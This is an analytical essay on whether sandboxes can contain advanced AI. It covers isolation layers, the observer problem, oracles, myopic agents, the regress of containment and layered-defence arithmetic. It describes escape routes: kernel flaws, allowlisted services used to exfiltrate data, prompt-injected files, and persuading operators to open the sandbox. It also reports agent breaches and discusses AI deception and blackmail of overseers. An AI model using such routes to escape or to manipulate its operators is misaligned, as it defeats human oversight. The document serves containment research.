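# Can sandboxes contain advanced AI systems? The observer problem, the regress of containment, and the record so far

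## What a sandbox is and what it means for one to hold

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact. Programmers have used sandboxes for decades to run untrusted code. Phones run apps in them, and security researchers open suspected malware in them to see what it does. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects several definitions, most of which describe a controlled environment where untrusted software can reach only the resources the sandbox's operators have authorised.

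AI developers adopted sandboxing when they began to let language models use computers. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. Some of those steps will be mistaken or harmful, and some will be things nobody thought to forbid. Containment means restricting the system's environment, rather than its goals, to keep its effects within limits its operators have set. For example, a developer can contain a model by running it on a machine that holds no customer records, instead of training it not to delete them.

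### How an agent acts

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or send a message by itself. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how OpenAI's system turns that text into action. The model proposes a command, and a separate program, the orchestrator, passes it to an isolated environment, collects the output and adds it to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model returns an answer with no command in it.

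A sandbox usually encloses the commands a model issues, while the model itself runs elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built its testing software this way. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a controlling program that sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in at the model's request. Sandboxing the commands therefore doesn't keep the files an agent reads from going to the model's provider, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns users of its programming agent Claude Code. The controlling program also needs defending, because it handles text that comes out of the sandbox. AISI lists attacks on that program by a sandboxed agent as a possible future risk.

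Most agents also need network access to fetch current data, call outside services and install software packages. Operators seldom block all egress, the routes by which traffic leaves the sandbox for an outside network. Xu and colleagues explain that all outgoing requests from OpenAI's hosted containers pass through a proxy. This intermediary program checks each request against an allowlist of the outside services that a sandboxed program may contact. It also inserts passwords and keys into requests as they leave, so the model and the container handle only placeholders.

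### Forms of isolation, from weak to strong

The lightest form of sandbox restricts a single process, or running program. To do anything beyond pure calculation, a program must make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, devices and network connections. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes sandboxes that check these calls against a set of rules and refuse the ones the rules forbid. The program still shares the kernel with everything else on the machine and sees the same operating system as any other program. A sandbox may also cover only some of what a program does. The one built into Claude Code restricts shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and add-ons run directly on the user's machine unless the user puts the whole program behind a boundary. Java's sandbox had bugs for some twenty years, and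 Krzyzanowski concludes from its history that building a sandbox is harder than it looks.

A container goes further and gives each application its own view of the operating system, with its own files and processes, but it still shares the host machine's kernel. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that a container's package holds only the programs and libraries the application needs, and the host's kernel supplies the rest. A serious flaw in that kernel can therefore expose the host and every other container on it.

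A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, including the kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes sandboxes that give each coding agent its own small virtual machine. According to a guide from the University of Cambridge, such an agent can still reach the project folder it started from, whatever the user brings in, and the network as far as policy allows. The virtual machine also shares the hypervisor and the physical processor and memory with its host. Shared hardware can serve as a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not designed for communication.

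Security engineers say that each step shrinks the attack surface, the set of points where a program inside can send input to the barrier and so look for a mistake in it. A kernel accepts hundreds of kinds of request from an ordinary container, while a hypervisor usually accepts far fewer. A hypervisor can still have flaws, and *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) pointed to some in leading products that let a program in the virtual machine reach the host. It also singled out graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run, because they shared memory with the host and lacked the protections built into ordinary processors.

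Giving the agent its own computer removes the shared processor, memory and hypervisor, but the network link remains, and changes to the machine could carry over from one test to the next. Babcock and colleagues call for hardware that operators can restore to a pristine state after each test. They also call for blocking any access that would let the system rewrite firmware, the low-level software stored in the machine's components. Altered firmware would survive an ordinary reinstallation of the operating system.

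An air gap, the strongest form of network isolation, means that the machine has no network connection. The machine still shares its physical surroundings with the world, and people still use it and carry storage media in and out. Babcock and colleagues note that a computation can be arranged to vary the machine's radio emissions, and that developers under pressure may add a connection to get around a technical problem. An air gap also limits the agent considerably, because it can no longer fetch packages or look anything up online.

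This ordering ranks separation from the host machine, and network access is largely a separate setting. A virtual machine with an open internet connection may leak more than a plain container with none. Operators also combine the forms. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes tests in which each container ran inside a hardened virtual machine, so that a model that broke out of the container would still be inside the virtual machine. Babcock and colleagues also recommend layers, because a system can attack an outer layer only after an inner one has failed, which gives the operators a chance to notice and shut the system down.

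### Three tasks

When people say that a sandbox held or failed, they may be referring to any of three tasks. The first is to stop the system from acting outside the sandbox, such as by altering a company's records or breaking into another firm's server. The second is to stop information from leaving. The third is to keep observations of the system trustworthy, so that logs and test scores reflect what it did.

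Babcock and colleagues combine two of these in their definition. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person across most kinds of work, and define containment as preventing unauthorised tampering with its environment and "maintaining the integrity of observations of the AGI during testing". The definition omits keeping information in, but their list of requirements includes it, beginning with preventing unintended input and output channels. They choose this emphasis because they want a container in which researchers can test a system they do not yet understand, and one that held the system but let it falsify the results would defeat that purpose. They also see a circular problem, because the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

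A sandbox that succeeds at one task may still fail at the others. Their example is a system trained to get high scores in the game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number its memory field can hold. A system that did the same would have touched nothing outside the game and sent nothing out, yet the score would no longer measure how well it plays. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) similarly notes that disconnecting a laboratory machine with an air gap does nothing to protect the tests or the monitoring.

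The tasks can also conflict. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports a complaint from corporate customers about Cowork, an office agent that Anthropic ran inside a virtual machine. The isolation that confined the agent also blocked the customers' security monitoring. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

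### Four ways of failing

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to repair its billing software. The agent works in a container that holds a copy of the code. Its allowlist has one entry, a public registry of software packages, because the billing software needs packages from there to run. The company wants the agent to affect nothing outside the container, the code to stay private, and the test results to be trustworthy. The arrangement can fail in four ways.

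**A flaw in the barrier.** The software that forms the barrier may contain a bug. For example, the kernel beneath the container might mishandle one kind of request, and the agent could exploit the mistake to take control of the host. In this case the company set everything up correctly, but the code was wrong. If nobody in a position to fix the bug knows about it, it is called a zero-day, because defenders have had no days to prepare. For their 2017 paper, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found critical ones, discovered within the previous two years, in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined. That search is old and is weak evidence about any particular product today, but it suggests that anyone relying on such a barrier should assume it has undiscovered flaws.

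**A permitted route put to another use.** The company allowed access to the registry for downloads. If the registry also accepts uploads, the billing code can leave by the same route, and the allowlist will pass the traffic because the destination is on it. Anthropic's Cowork had this flaw. Its allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service, and an outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead the agent to upload other files through that service to an attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic concluded that allowlisting an address grants access to every function reachable there, and it changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own credentials. In 2026 OpenAI's agents also left a sandbox through a service they were allowed to use.

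A **misconfigured sandbox** would have worked if somebody had set it up correctly. An engineer at the company means to allow access only to the registry but leaves the whole internet open, or starts the container with administrative rights over the host. AISI lists excessive privileges among the common misconfigurations in real systems, and says they arise easily in developer tools and hurried prototypes. An agent escapes when it gains access beyond the sandbox's boundary by defeating or misusing a control. Using excessive privileges to take over the host is therefore an escape, but contacting a website over a connection somebody left open is not, however serious the result. In several tests in 2026, models could reach the internet because somebody had left such a connection open.

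**A person can be persuaded to open the sandbox.** An agent might say that a package it needs is available only from another site and ask a busy engineer to add that site to the allowlist. If the engineer agrees, no software has failed, and the request may have been sincere. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and that they paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The persuader can also be an outsider. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that hid a credential theft among routine steps, and the agent carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic judged that only limits on the environment would have stopped it, because the instructions came from the legitimate user and the model's own safeguards had nothing unusual to detect.

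These failures call for different repairs. A software update can fix a flaw in the kernel, but not a registry that accepts uploads. The failures also differ in how much skill they require of the model. Finding a zero-day takes considerable skill, and persuading a wary engineer may too, but using an open connection takes hardly any. A breach is therefore weak evidence that a model is powerful unless we know which kind of failure caused it.

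### Three claims about sandboxes

Doubts about containment are older than today's agents. The 2017 paper by Babcock and colleagues quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who called intelligence "inherently impossible to control", and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Such remarks can express three different claims, each needing a different kind of evidence.

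The first claim is that no useful sandbox is free of leaks. An argument from principle could establish this even if no model had ever broken out. The claim is limited to useful sandboxes because a sealed machine that nobody consults might leak nothing of consequence. It also leaves open how much gets out and whether it matters.

The second claim is that a given sandbox will fail against a given model. This claim is empirical, and the answer can change whenever somebody patches the sandbox or releases a stronger model. A general proof that leaks exist does not settle it, because the model may be unable to find or use them. Even if the sandbox passes a run of tests against one model, it may fail against the next.

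The third claim is that sandboxing is not worth doing. This is a judgement about drawbacks and alternatives, and it does not follow from the other two claims. Babcock and colleagues agree with the sceptics that containment is not a long-term solution, and they doubt that any existing product would withstand an intelligence greater than ours. They still recommend building containers to test systems in while researchers work on other ways to make them safe. Whether that is sound advice depends on how much harm an imperfect sandbox prevents, what its operators would do without one, and whether having it leads them to run systems they otherwise wouldn't.

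## The observer problem: a system worth running must affect whoever watches it

The claim that no useful sandbox is free of leaks has a short argument behind it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, asked how people could safely build machines that go on to design still better machines. He suggested starting in virtual worlds, simulated environments inside a computer where a system could do as it liked without acting directly on our world. Ideally nothing would leak out of such a world, and Chalmers called this ideal the "leakproof singularity". He then argued that nobody can achieve it. His argument has five premises:

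1. A system that is useful or interesting to us must have some effect on us.
2. At the least, we must be able to observe it.
3. Observing it lets information out of its environment into ours, and that information affects us.
4. The people who run the system can open its environment, for example by connecting it to the internet.
5. A sufficiently intelligent system could work out what information would move those people to open it.

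Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence that communicates with us will leave its virtual world if it wants to. He defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such a system could describe the diseases it would cure, or the people who will die in the coming days unless somebody lets it help. It could also study human psychology until it knew which message would persuade someone to release it.

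The first three premises show only that a useful system leaks something. Chalmers says that a leakproof system is impossible, "or at least pointless", and "pointless" is more accurate because the premises concern only useful systems. Getting from a leak to an escape requires the last two premises, and even then the conclusion holds only for a system whose goals include leaving.

The name "observer problem" borrows from physics, where measuring a particle can disturb it. Chalmers is concerned with the reverse, the effect of the observed system on its observer, and his argument does not rely on quantum measurement. It would apply equally to someone reading a printout a week after the machine had stopped.

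### Information also leaks in

A system that knows enough about people can influence them without addressing them. Chalmers imagines a superintelligence with access to human texts, which it could use to model our psychology. It could then behave in ways that lead its observers to let it out, even if it never speaks to them. A leakproof container would therefore also have to keep information about us from getting in.

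Nobody can do that completely, because people design the virtual world and leave traces of themselves in it. An inhabitant might notice that every measurement in its world rounds off at the same decimal place, and infer that somebody built the world on a machine with limited memory. Chalmers recommends minimizing such quirks, along with any other hint of a designer. He still expects a superintelligence to find clues that we missed, and thinks the mere possibility of designers might lead it to plan an escape.

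Today's systems are far from meeting these conditions. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so a model has learned much of what Chalmers wanted to keep from it before it enters a sandbox. A coding agent then also reads the files of the company using it, including comments, error messages and names. Operators can still withhold particular facts, such as passwords or the details of their monitoring, but not general knowledge of people. Whether models use such clues to recognise that they are in a test is an empirical question.

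### What Chalmers recommends

Chalmers calls the leakproof singularity "an unattainable ideal", but he thinks confinement is more promising for systems at or somewhat above human level. He says it is reasonable to expect that people could observe such systems, at least initially, without giving them control over our world. He says we should "certainly" design AI in virtual worlds, which he considers almost certainly safer than building AI with a physical body.

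Two of his maxims apply directly to sandboxes. One is to minimise input, and the other is "no red pills", which means that nothing a system can do inside its environment should open a way out. The phrase comes from the film *The Matrix*, in which taking a red pill lets a person out of a simulated world.

Operators can use the observation period to decide what to do next. If the systems have undesirable properties, the operators can keep them isolated and slow the simulation down, though Chalmers thinks that switching it off would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious. If the systems seem helpful, the operators can lower the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later connecting the systems to machinery in our world and giving them access to their own code.

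He also suggests running the simulated world and the systems' minds as separate processes. A system that explored its world would then not find its own "brain" there, and would have more trouble enhancing itself. Agents built on language models are similar, since the model usually runs outside the sandbox.

Turchin (2021) makes a similar distinction between moderately and extremely capable systems. He models confinement on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, with several levels of defence, one of which limits what the system can do. He thinks these might contain a system of roughly human ability but not a superintelligence, and he treats confinement as an addition to other safety measures.

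### From leaks to oracles

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated Chalmers's problem as a question of computer security. He defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", reviewed existing solutions and proposed a protocol for communicating with a confined system. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm while people benefited from the system's intelligence. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped the protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

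Other researchers tried to narrow what the system does. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this restricted system is hard to control. A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains that an answer can contain a trap or manipulate the reader, and that readers may come to depend on the oracle. People who follow every answer have handed over their decisions, even if the oracle never deceives them or escapes.

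The same paper still holds that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs. That seems right if we compare an oracle with an otherwise identical system that can also act for itself, because the second system has every means of influence the oracle has, plus others. But an oracle may still not be safe enough to build. The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* objects that a process much more powerful than its makers, and without their values, is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

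After OpenAI's agents left a sandbox in the summer of 2026, commentators made the argument with ordinary products instead of virtual worlds or hypothetical oracles. A machine locked away forever without a network connection is contained but useless, they argued. Asking it to design a medicine or write software opens a channel to the world, and people want the machine because of that channel. On this view, a capable system may never need to break through a firewall, because it can persuade an operator.

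### Does a leak amount to a loss of control?

A thermometer affects whoever reads it without controlling them. To control its observer through a leak, a system must be able to choose what gets out, have enough bandwidth to send an effective message, and predict how the observer will respond. The observer must also be able to do what the system wants. Operators can address each condition separately, even though they can't close the channel altogether.

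A laboratory can start by limiting the reader's authority. Chalmers is right that somebody can open the environment, but that person need not be the one who reads the output. The laboratory could have one team read the output and another run the network controls, and require two people to approve any change. This makes an escape harder, although the readers can still repeat what they have read to their colleagues. It does less to prevent harm that needs no escape, because a reader who builds a machine from the system's plans lets the system affect the world without touching the network controls.

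Prediction is the most doubtful step. Chalmers assumes that a superintelligence could find a message that would get it released, which presupposes that such a message exists. Intelligence helps a system find the best message available, but the best one may not be good enough, just as a perfect chess player can still lose from a hopeless position. If a reader sees only a single number and has no power to change anything, there may be nothing persuasive to send. But the operators can't easily tell whether a persuasive message exists, because they would need to know how every possible reader would respond to every possible message, including messages that no human would think of.

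Babcock and colleagues say that some natural goals would encourage a system under test to convince its developers and operators to do dangerous things. How often such persuasion would work is an empirical question. Chalmers's premise about persuasion is best read as a conjecture about systems far above human ability. His advice about earlier systems suggests that he would not apply the premise to them without qualification.

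The 2026 version often comes with a further argument, that the operators must succeed every time while the system needs to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt to get out has a one in a thousand chance of success. A thousand independent, uninterrupted attempts give the system about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operators instead catch one failed attempt in ten and end the run when they do, the system's chance of ever getting out is only about 1%, however many attempts it would otherwise have made.

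Both figures use invented probabilities, but comparing them shows how much the argument depends on assumptions about detection. Persuasion is harder to detect than an attack on software because a failed attempt may look like an ordinary answer. Detection also fails as a safeguard if the operators respond to a warning by restarting the same system.

### What twenty answers can do

Operators can also limit how much an oracle says. If an operator asks twenty questions and allows only yes or no, each answer doubles the number of possible replies, so the twenty together select one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 messages. This is 20 bits of information, less than three letters of ordinary computer text, so the oracle can't fit in a speech or a copy of itself, however much it knows about psychology.

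Restricting an oracle to short answers does not restrict what the reader does with them. Suppose a chemist has a list of 1,048,576 candidate drugs and uses each one-bit answer to halve it. After twenty answers, one drug is left, and she makes it. The oracle chose that drug without describing a molecule, because she supplied everything else needed to make it. If a drug on the list has a delayed toxic effect that she doesn't know about, twenty bits are enough for the oracle to select it.

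The bound is still useful. If nothing else gets out, and the chemist's behaviour depends only on the answers, the oracle can cause at most 1,048,576 different courses of action. If all of them were acceptable, it wouldn't matter which one the oracle picked. People could check that by reviewing each outcome if there were only two, but not if there were a million.

Yampolskiy built his protocol on this idea. He would ask the system only "safe questions", those a person could answer without its help. In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the system which to try first, and it answers with one bit. If exactly one of the cures works and the system misleads the scientist, humanity still gets the cure, but three years later. Choosing at random would take four and a half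 years on average, so a truthful answer saves a year and a half.

The safety of this exchange depends on the experts who approve the two options beforehand, and they may overlook information that the system has. The system also can't contribute a new idea, which removes much of the reason for consulting a superintelligence. Critics doubt that anyone can construct such questions for non-trivial problems. They also expect a determined system to gradually persuade people to relax the rules. Over a series of questions, choices that are harmless individually may also be harmful in combination.

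The count must also cover the system's whole working life. At one bit each, twenty answers a day come to 7,300 bits in a year, or about 900 characters, enough for a substantial paragraph. Any covert channel adds to the total. Yampolskiy, for example, imagines a system using its processor fan to signal in Morse code.

Today's agents far exceed these limits. A coding agent that delivers 3,000 lines of 40 characters each has sent 960,000 bits, and its user will probably run the code on real machines. Reviewers can inspect the code for faults, but they can't reduce it to twenty bits without losing the product.

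Some proposals therefore try to change the system's incentives rather than narrow the channel. In one, the oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would read it, which removes its incentive to include anything meant to influence a reader.

### Sealing the observer in with the system

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) developed another way of changing the incentives and proved a theorem about it. Their design uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. They worry that a sufficiently capable agent might earn the most by seizing power over the people who give the rewards and then rewarding itself.

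Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints short texts on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode lasts at most *m* steps. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of zero. The next episode can begin only after an operator has returned and the door has locked.

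The agent is "myopic", meaning that it maximizes reward only within the current episode. At each step *j* it picks the action with the greatest expected value of *r*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *r*ₘ₋₁, the rewards remaining in the episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent persuades the operator to leave after 40. It loses the rewards it would have received in the other 60, and anything the operator then does outside comes too late to add to its score, so it gains nothing from power over the outside world.

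This design allows the agent to affect the operator who watches it. The operator may leave the room remembering the agent's ideas, so information does get out, but by then the agent no longer gains from what it told him. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence would get out if it wanted to, and Cohen and colleagues try to design an agent that doesn't want to.

The room alone isn't enough to contain the agent, because the agent acts on beliefs it has to learn. Suppose it comes to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It might then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter that memory. This belief fits the agent's experience just as well as the belief that its reward is what the operator gives, as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

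The mathematical part of the design is meant to make the agent favour the harmless belief. The agent considers many models of the world, each a program that predicts observations and rewards. Before seeing any evidence, it gives each model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more cells of memory than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. A model can leave the outside world frozen while the door is shut and update it between episodes. A model in which rewards depend on outside events during the episode has to simulate those events as well, which should take more memory.

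Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. They prove that the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches one as β approaches zero. They also prove that the agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it is learning. Under their assumptions, a system can be useful without seeking to influence anything outside its room.

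The assumptions carry a great deal of weight:

- **The truth is among the agent's models.** To guarantee this, the agent must consider an immense range of programs, including one that simulates the entire world. The authors describe the algorithm as "wildly intractable".
- **Harmful models take more memory.** The theorem assumes this of every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign. The supporting evidence comes from ten simple control tasks, in which successful agents tended to use larger neural networks for larger environments. The authors say that this does not settle the matter, and that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.
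- **Nobody has tampered with the computer.** The proof concerns the algorithm as written, so it says nothing about a machine that runs something else.
- **The room is opaque.** The proposed room is a glass box inside layers of concrete and near-vacuum, with a metal cage to block radio waves. A change in pressure would erase the computer's memory and blow up the whole installation. The aim is to keep what the operator could signal during an episode below a chosen number of bits, so even this room has a limit on leaks and no guarantee of zero.

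The theorem is also asymptotic, as the title indicates. It describes what happens eventually, without a bound on how long that takes. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but the early period is also when the operators have the least experience with the agent.

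The design would also be difficult to apply to a current language model. The agent in the theorem maximises the reward for one episode by definition, but developers shape a language model's behaviour through training. Rewarding the model one episode at a time doesn't prove that it has learned no goals that extend beyond the episode, so developers would need a way to verify that the trained model's objective is myopic.

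Even an agent that worked as intended could give bad advice. It is rewarded for satisfying the operator, so it has an incentive to be convincing, but to be correct only as far as the operator can judge. Cohen and colleagues regard such deception as a fault that people can safely correct by trial and error. They suggest sending in a team during the next episode to ask the agent for the best argument that its previous proposal will fail. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten harm outside unless the operator rewarded it. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves.

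That answer works for a threat, because the operator knows there is something to refuse. It doesn't help with a faulty bridge design that the operator believes is sound. The agent neither gains nor loses anything if the bridge falls, because the episode will have ended long before anyone drives across it.

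## The regress argument: every container depends on something outside it

The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove holds only if the sealed room and the computer inside it work as designed. Somebody has to check that they do, and the checker can make mistakes. The regress argument extends this worry to every container, because each one depends on something outside it that must also be protected or checked, and the series seems to have no natural end.

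The argument has no standard statement. The general wording above is a reconstruction from versions that appear in work on compilers, mathematical proof and the supervision of AI. These versions concern three kinds of safeguard: walls, watchers and verifiers.

### Walls

A container relies on the host's kernel to keep programs apart. An operator who distrusts the kernel can put the container inside a virtual machine, but must then rely on the hypervisor, which relies on the processor and its firmware. Those rely on their manufacturers and on whoever has physical access to the machine.

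This version of the argument is also a reconstruction when applied to AI sandboxes. Its best-known support comes from a lecture about compilers, the programs that translate human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that a compiler can carry a hidden fault that appears nowhere in its source code.

He began with a harmless example. Programmers often write a compiler in its own language, so that each version compiles the next. Suppose they want it to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write the number into the source once and compile it. The new compiler recognises the symbol, so they can replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. Each later version gets the number from the compiler that built it, though the number no longer appears in the source.

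A malicious change can persist in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that it inserted a backdoor into the login program. The compiler also repeated the alteration whenever it compiled a new copy of itself, so he could remove it from the source code. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that such faults are harder to detect at lower levels, down to the processor's microcode. An operator could therefore read all of a hypervisor's source code and still be running a program that does something different. According to the summary printed with the lecture, it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, which moves the regress from programs to people.

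Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report, and a 1974 study by Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already described the problem. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) shows that a build tool other than the compiler can sustain the same kind of attack. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) applies Thompson's question to AI coding agents that modify themselves, where the root of trust will in many cases "no longer be human".

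### Watchers

A system's output can influence any monitor that reads it, by persuading a human, misleading a program or exploiting a bug in the program. A second monitor could check the first, but it would depend on reports that the contained system may already have influenced. Turchin recommends that another controller supervise every operator of a confined AI, and that a simple AI watch the operators for drowsiness and emotional changes. He also warns that switching the system off may not end the risk, because its escape plan may rely on staff reading its logs to find out what went wrong.

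Gumbau Mezquita (2026) formalizes this version in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He imagines a tower with an AGI at the bottom, where each supervisor certifies the system below it. However tall the tower is, nobody certifies the supervisor at the top, so every certificate lower down depends on that supervisor working correctly.

He argues that no choice of supervisor avoids the problem. A supervisor weaker than the system it oversees can inspect only part of the system's behaviour, and the system may misbehave in the rest. If the supervisor is general enough to inspect everything, the same undecidability results that prevented anyone from certifying the original system apply to it too.

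### Verifiers

Developers might prove in advance that a system is safe instead of watching it. Yampolskiy (2016) argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that such a proof deserves no more trust than whatever checked it, and that the checker needs checking too. He quotes the mathematician Cristian Calude and colleagues, who observed that we eventually run out of checkers and that all of them could have made a mistake. The last checker is typically a single human, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify.

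Yampolskiy considers two ways to end the regress. A verifier could check itself, but an error in it might make it report that it has none. Or people could accept one verifier without justification, as mathematicians accept an axiom. He concludes that further checking can keep raising the probability that a proof is correct but can never make it certain. He applies this to his own paper, which he says is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

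He then infers that AI is unverifiable "and so potentially unsafe". By this standard a pocket calculator is also potentially unsafe, since somebody had to check its design and could have made a mistake. The regress of verifiers limits what anyone can know about any machine, so it is no reason to think that an AI system is more likely to fail than a calculator, although there are plenty of other reasons to think so.

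### Is the regress vicious?

Philosophers call a regress vicious if the first item cannot function until the whole endless series has been completed. If everyone had to borrow money from someone else before lending it, for example, no loan could ever take place. Other regresses are harmless. Every whole number is followed by another, but the number 1 does not depend on the numbers after it.

The regress of containers is finite. It runs from the kernel to the hypervisor, the processor, the building and the staff, and ends after a few steps with things that nothing further protects. A container holds if the things it depends on work, even if no one has proved that they do. The regress therefore threatens only our knowledge that the container will hold.

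The regress undermines that knowledge only if it has to be certain. If every check were worthless until somebody had checked the checker, nobody could learn anything by checking, including whether the regress argument is sound. If a high probability is enough, each check can add some assurance before anyone has checked the checker. Yampolskiy accepts this, and says that probabilistic methods should provide as much assurance "as we are willing to pay for".

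The tower of supervisors depends on Gumbau Mezquita's premise that a supervisor must represent everything the supervised system might do, and so must be equally general. Engineers can reject this premise, because a control on a boundary can work without representing all of that behavior. A gate that blocks every message longer than one bit works the same way however capable the sender is. Turchin likewise proposes gatekeeper programs simple enough that nobody needs to secure them in turn. The theorem also assumes that each supervisor rewrites itself, but Gumbau Mezquita's reasons for making supervisors general don't show that they must do this, and operators could freeze their code. He accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if a rigid monitor allows a system only a few fixed kinds of change, though this somewhat limits the system's ability to improve.

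However, a simple gate can't judge what passes through it. A monitor that has to decide whether 3,000 lines of code contain a trap must understand the code, and it can make mistakes in doing so. The regress of watchers therefore has a plausible stopping point when the task is to limit what crosses the boundary, but it is much harder to stop when the task is to judge whether the contents are safe.

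### Where security engineers stop

Security engineers end the regress by choosing a trusted computing base, which is the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" means only that the claim relies on these parts, which may not be trustworthy. Anything outside the base can fail or turn hostile without making the claim false. In a well-designed sandbox, the AI model is outside the base, so the claim does not depend on the model behaving well.

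The engineer then keeps the base small, because people can examine a small base more thoroughly. It can stay small because a barrier need not be as complex as what it contains. The rule "drop every outgoing message" takes one line to state, however large the model is.

Real bases are often much larger than this ideal. For the billing agent in its container, the base includes the host's entire kernel, the software that creates containers, the proxy that checks the allowlist and the program that relays the agent's commands. It also includes the processor and every engineer who can change any of these.

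Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, applied similar reasoning to Thompson's compiler. His method uses a second compiler that the tester has decided to trust. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the test has three steps:

1. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the trusted compiler. The result may differ from the suspect in its machine code, but should behave as the source specifies.
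2. The tester uses that result to compile the same source again.
3. The tester compares the new file with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the files match, and certain other assumptions hold, the suspect compiler does what its source code specifies. Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a small one with a deliberate corruption and a large one used in industry.

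A defender of the regress argument will point to the phrase "certain other assumptions". If the second compiler carries the same corruption as the first, the files could match and both be wrong. A match also doesn't show whether the source contains ordinary mistakes. Stopping the regress therefore guarantees that the agent can contact only what is on the list, provided the base works as described. Further engineering can make that condition more likely to hold but can't remove it.

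This reply is correct, though it applies equally to bridges, which stand only if the steel is as strong as the supplier claimed. The important difference is that a capable agent may search the trusted computing base for a flaw, and the regress argument doesn't show how likely the agent is to find one.

Wheeler's method still requires trust, but it depends on two compilers not having gone wrong in the same way, rather than on a single compiler. Operators who put one sandbox inside another rely on a similar assumption.

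### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a sandbox has three layers, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same attempt with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The sandbox therefore fails far less often than any single layer would, but over a million attempts the chance of at least one breach is still 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

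Now suppose that one shared cause defeats all three layers once in 1,000 attempts. It might be a stolen administrator password that works on every layer, or a flaw in the processor that runs them all. When a container runs inside a virtual machine, as in AISI's escape tests, both barriers depend on the same processor. The chance of a breach per attempt rises to about 0.001001, nearly all of it from the shared cause. The chance of at least one breach reaches 63% after about 1,000 attempts instead of a million.

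A fourth independent layer of the same quality would reduce the chance of a breach only from 0.001001 to 0.00100001, or by about a tenth of one per cent. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would nearly halve the chance of a breach. An operator in this position should spend the money on a separate administrator and separate passwords before buying another layer.

The attacker's ability is a shared cause of failure across layers. Turchin objects to multiplying probabilities because a powerful enough agent may get through every stage or find a way around all of them. Suppose 98% of models can't break any layer, while the other 2% have a 50% chance of breaking each one. An average layer then fails once in 100 attempts, as before. But all three layers fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or once in 400 attempts, which is 2,500 times as often as multiplying the average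 rates would give. Tests that report only an average failure rate for each layer would not reveal this.

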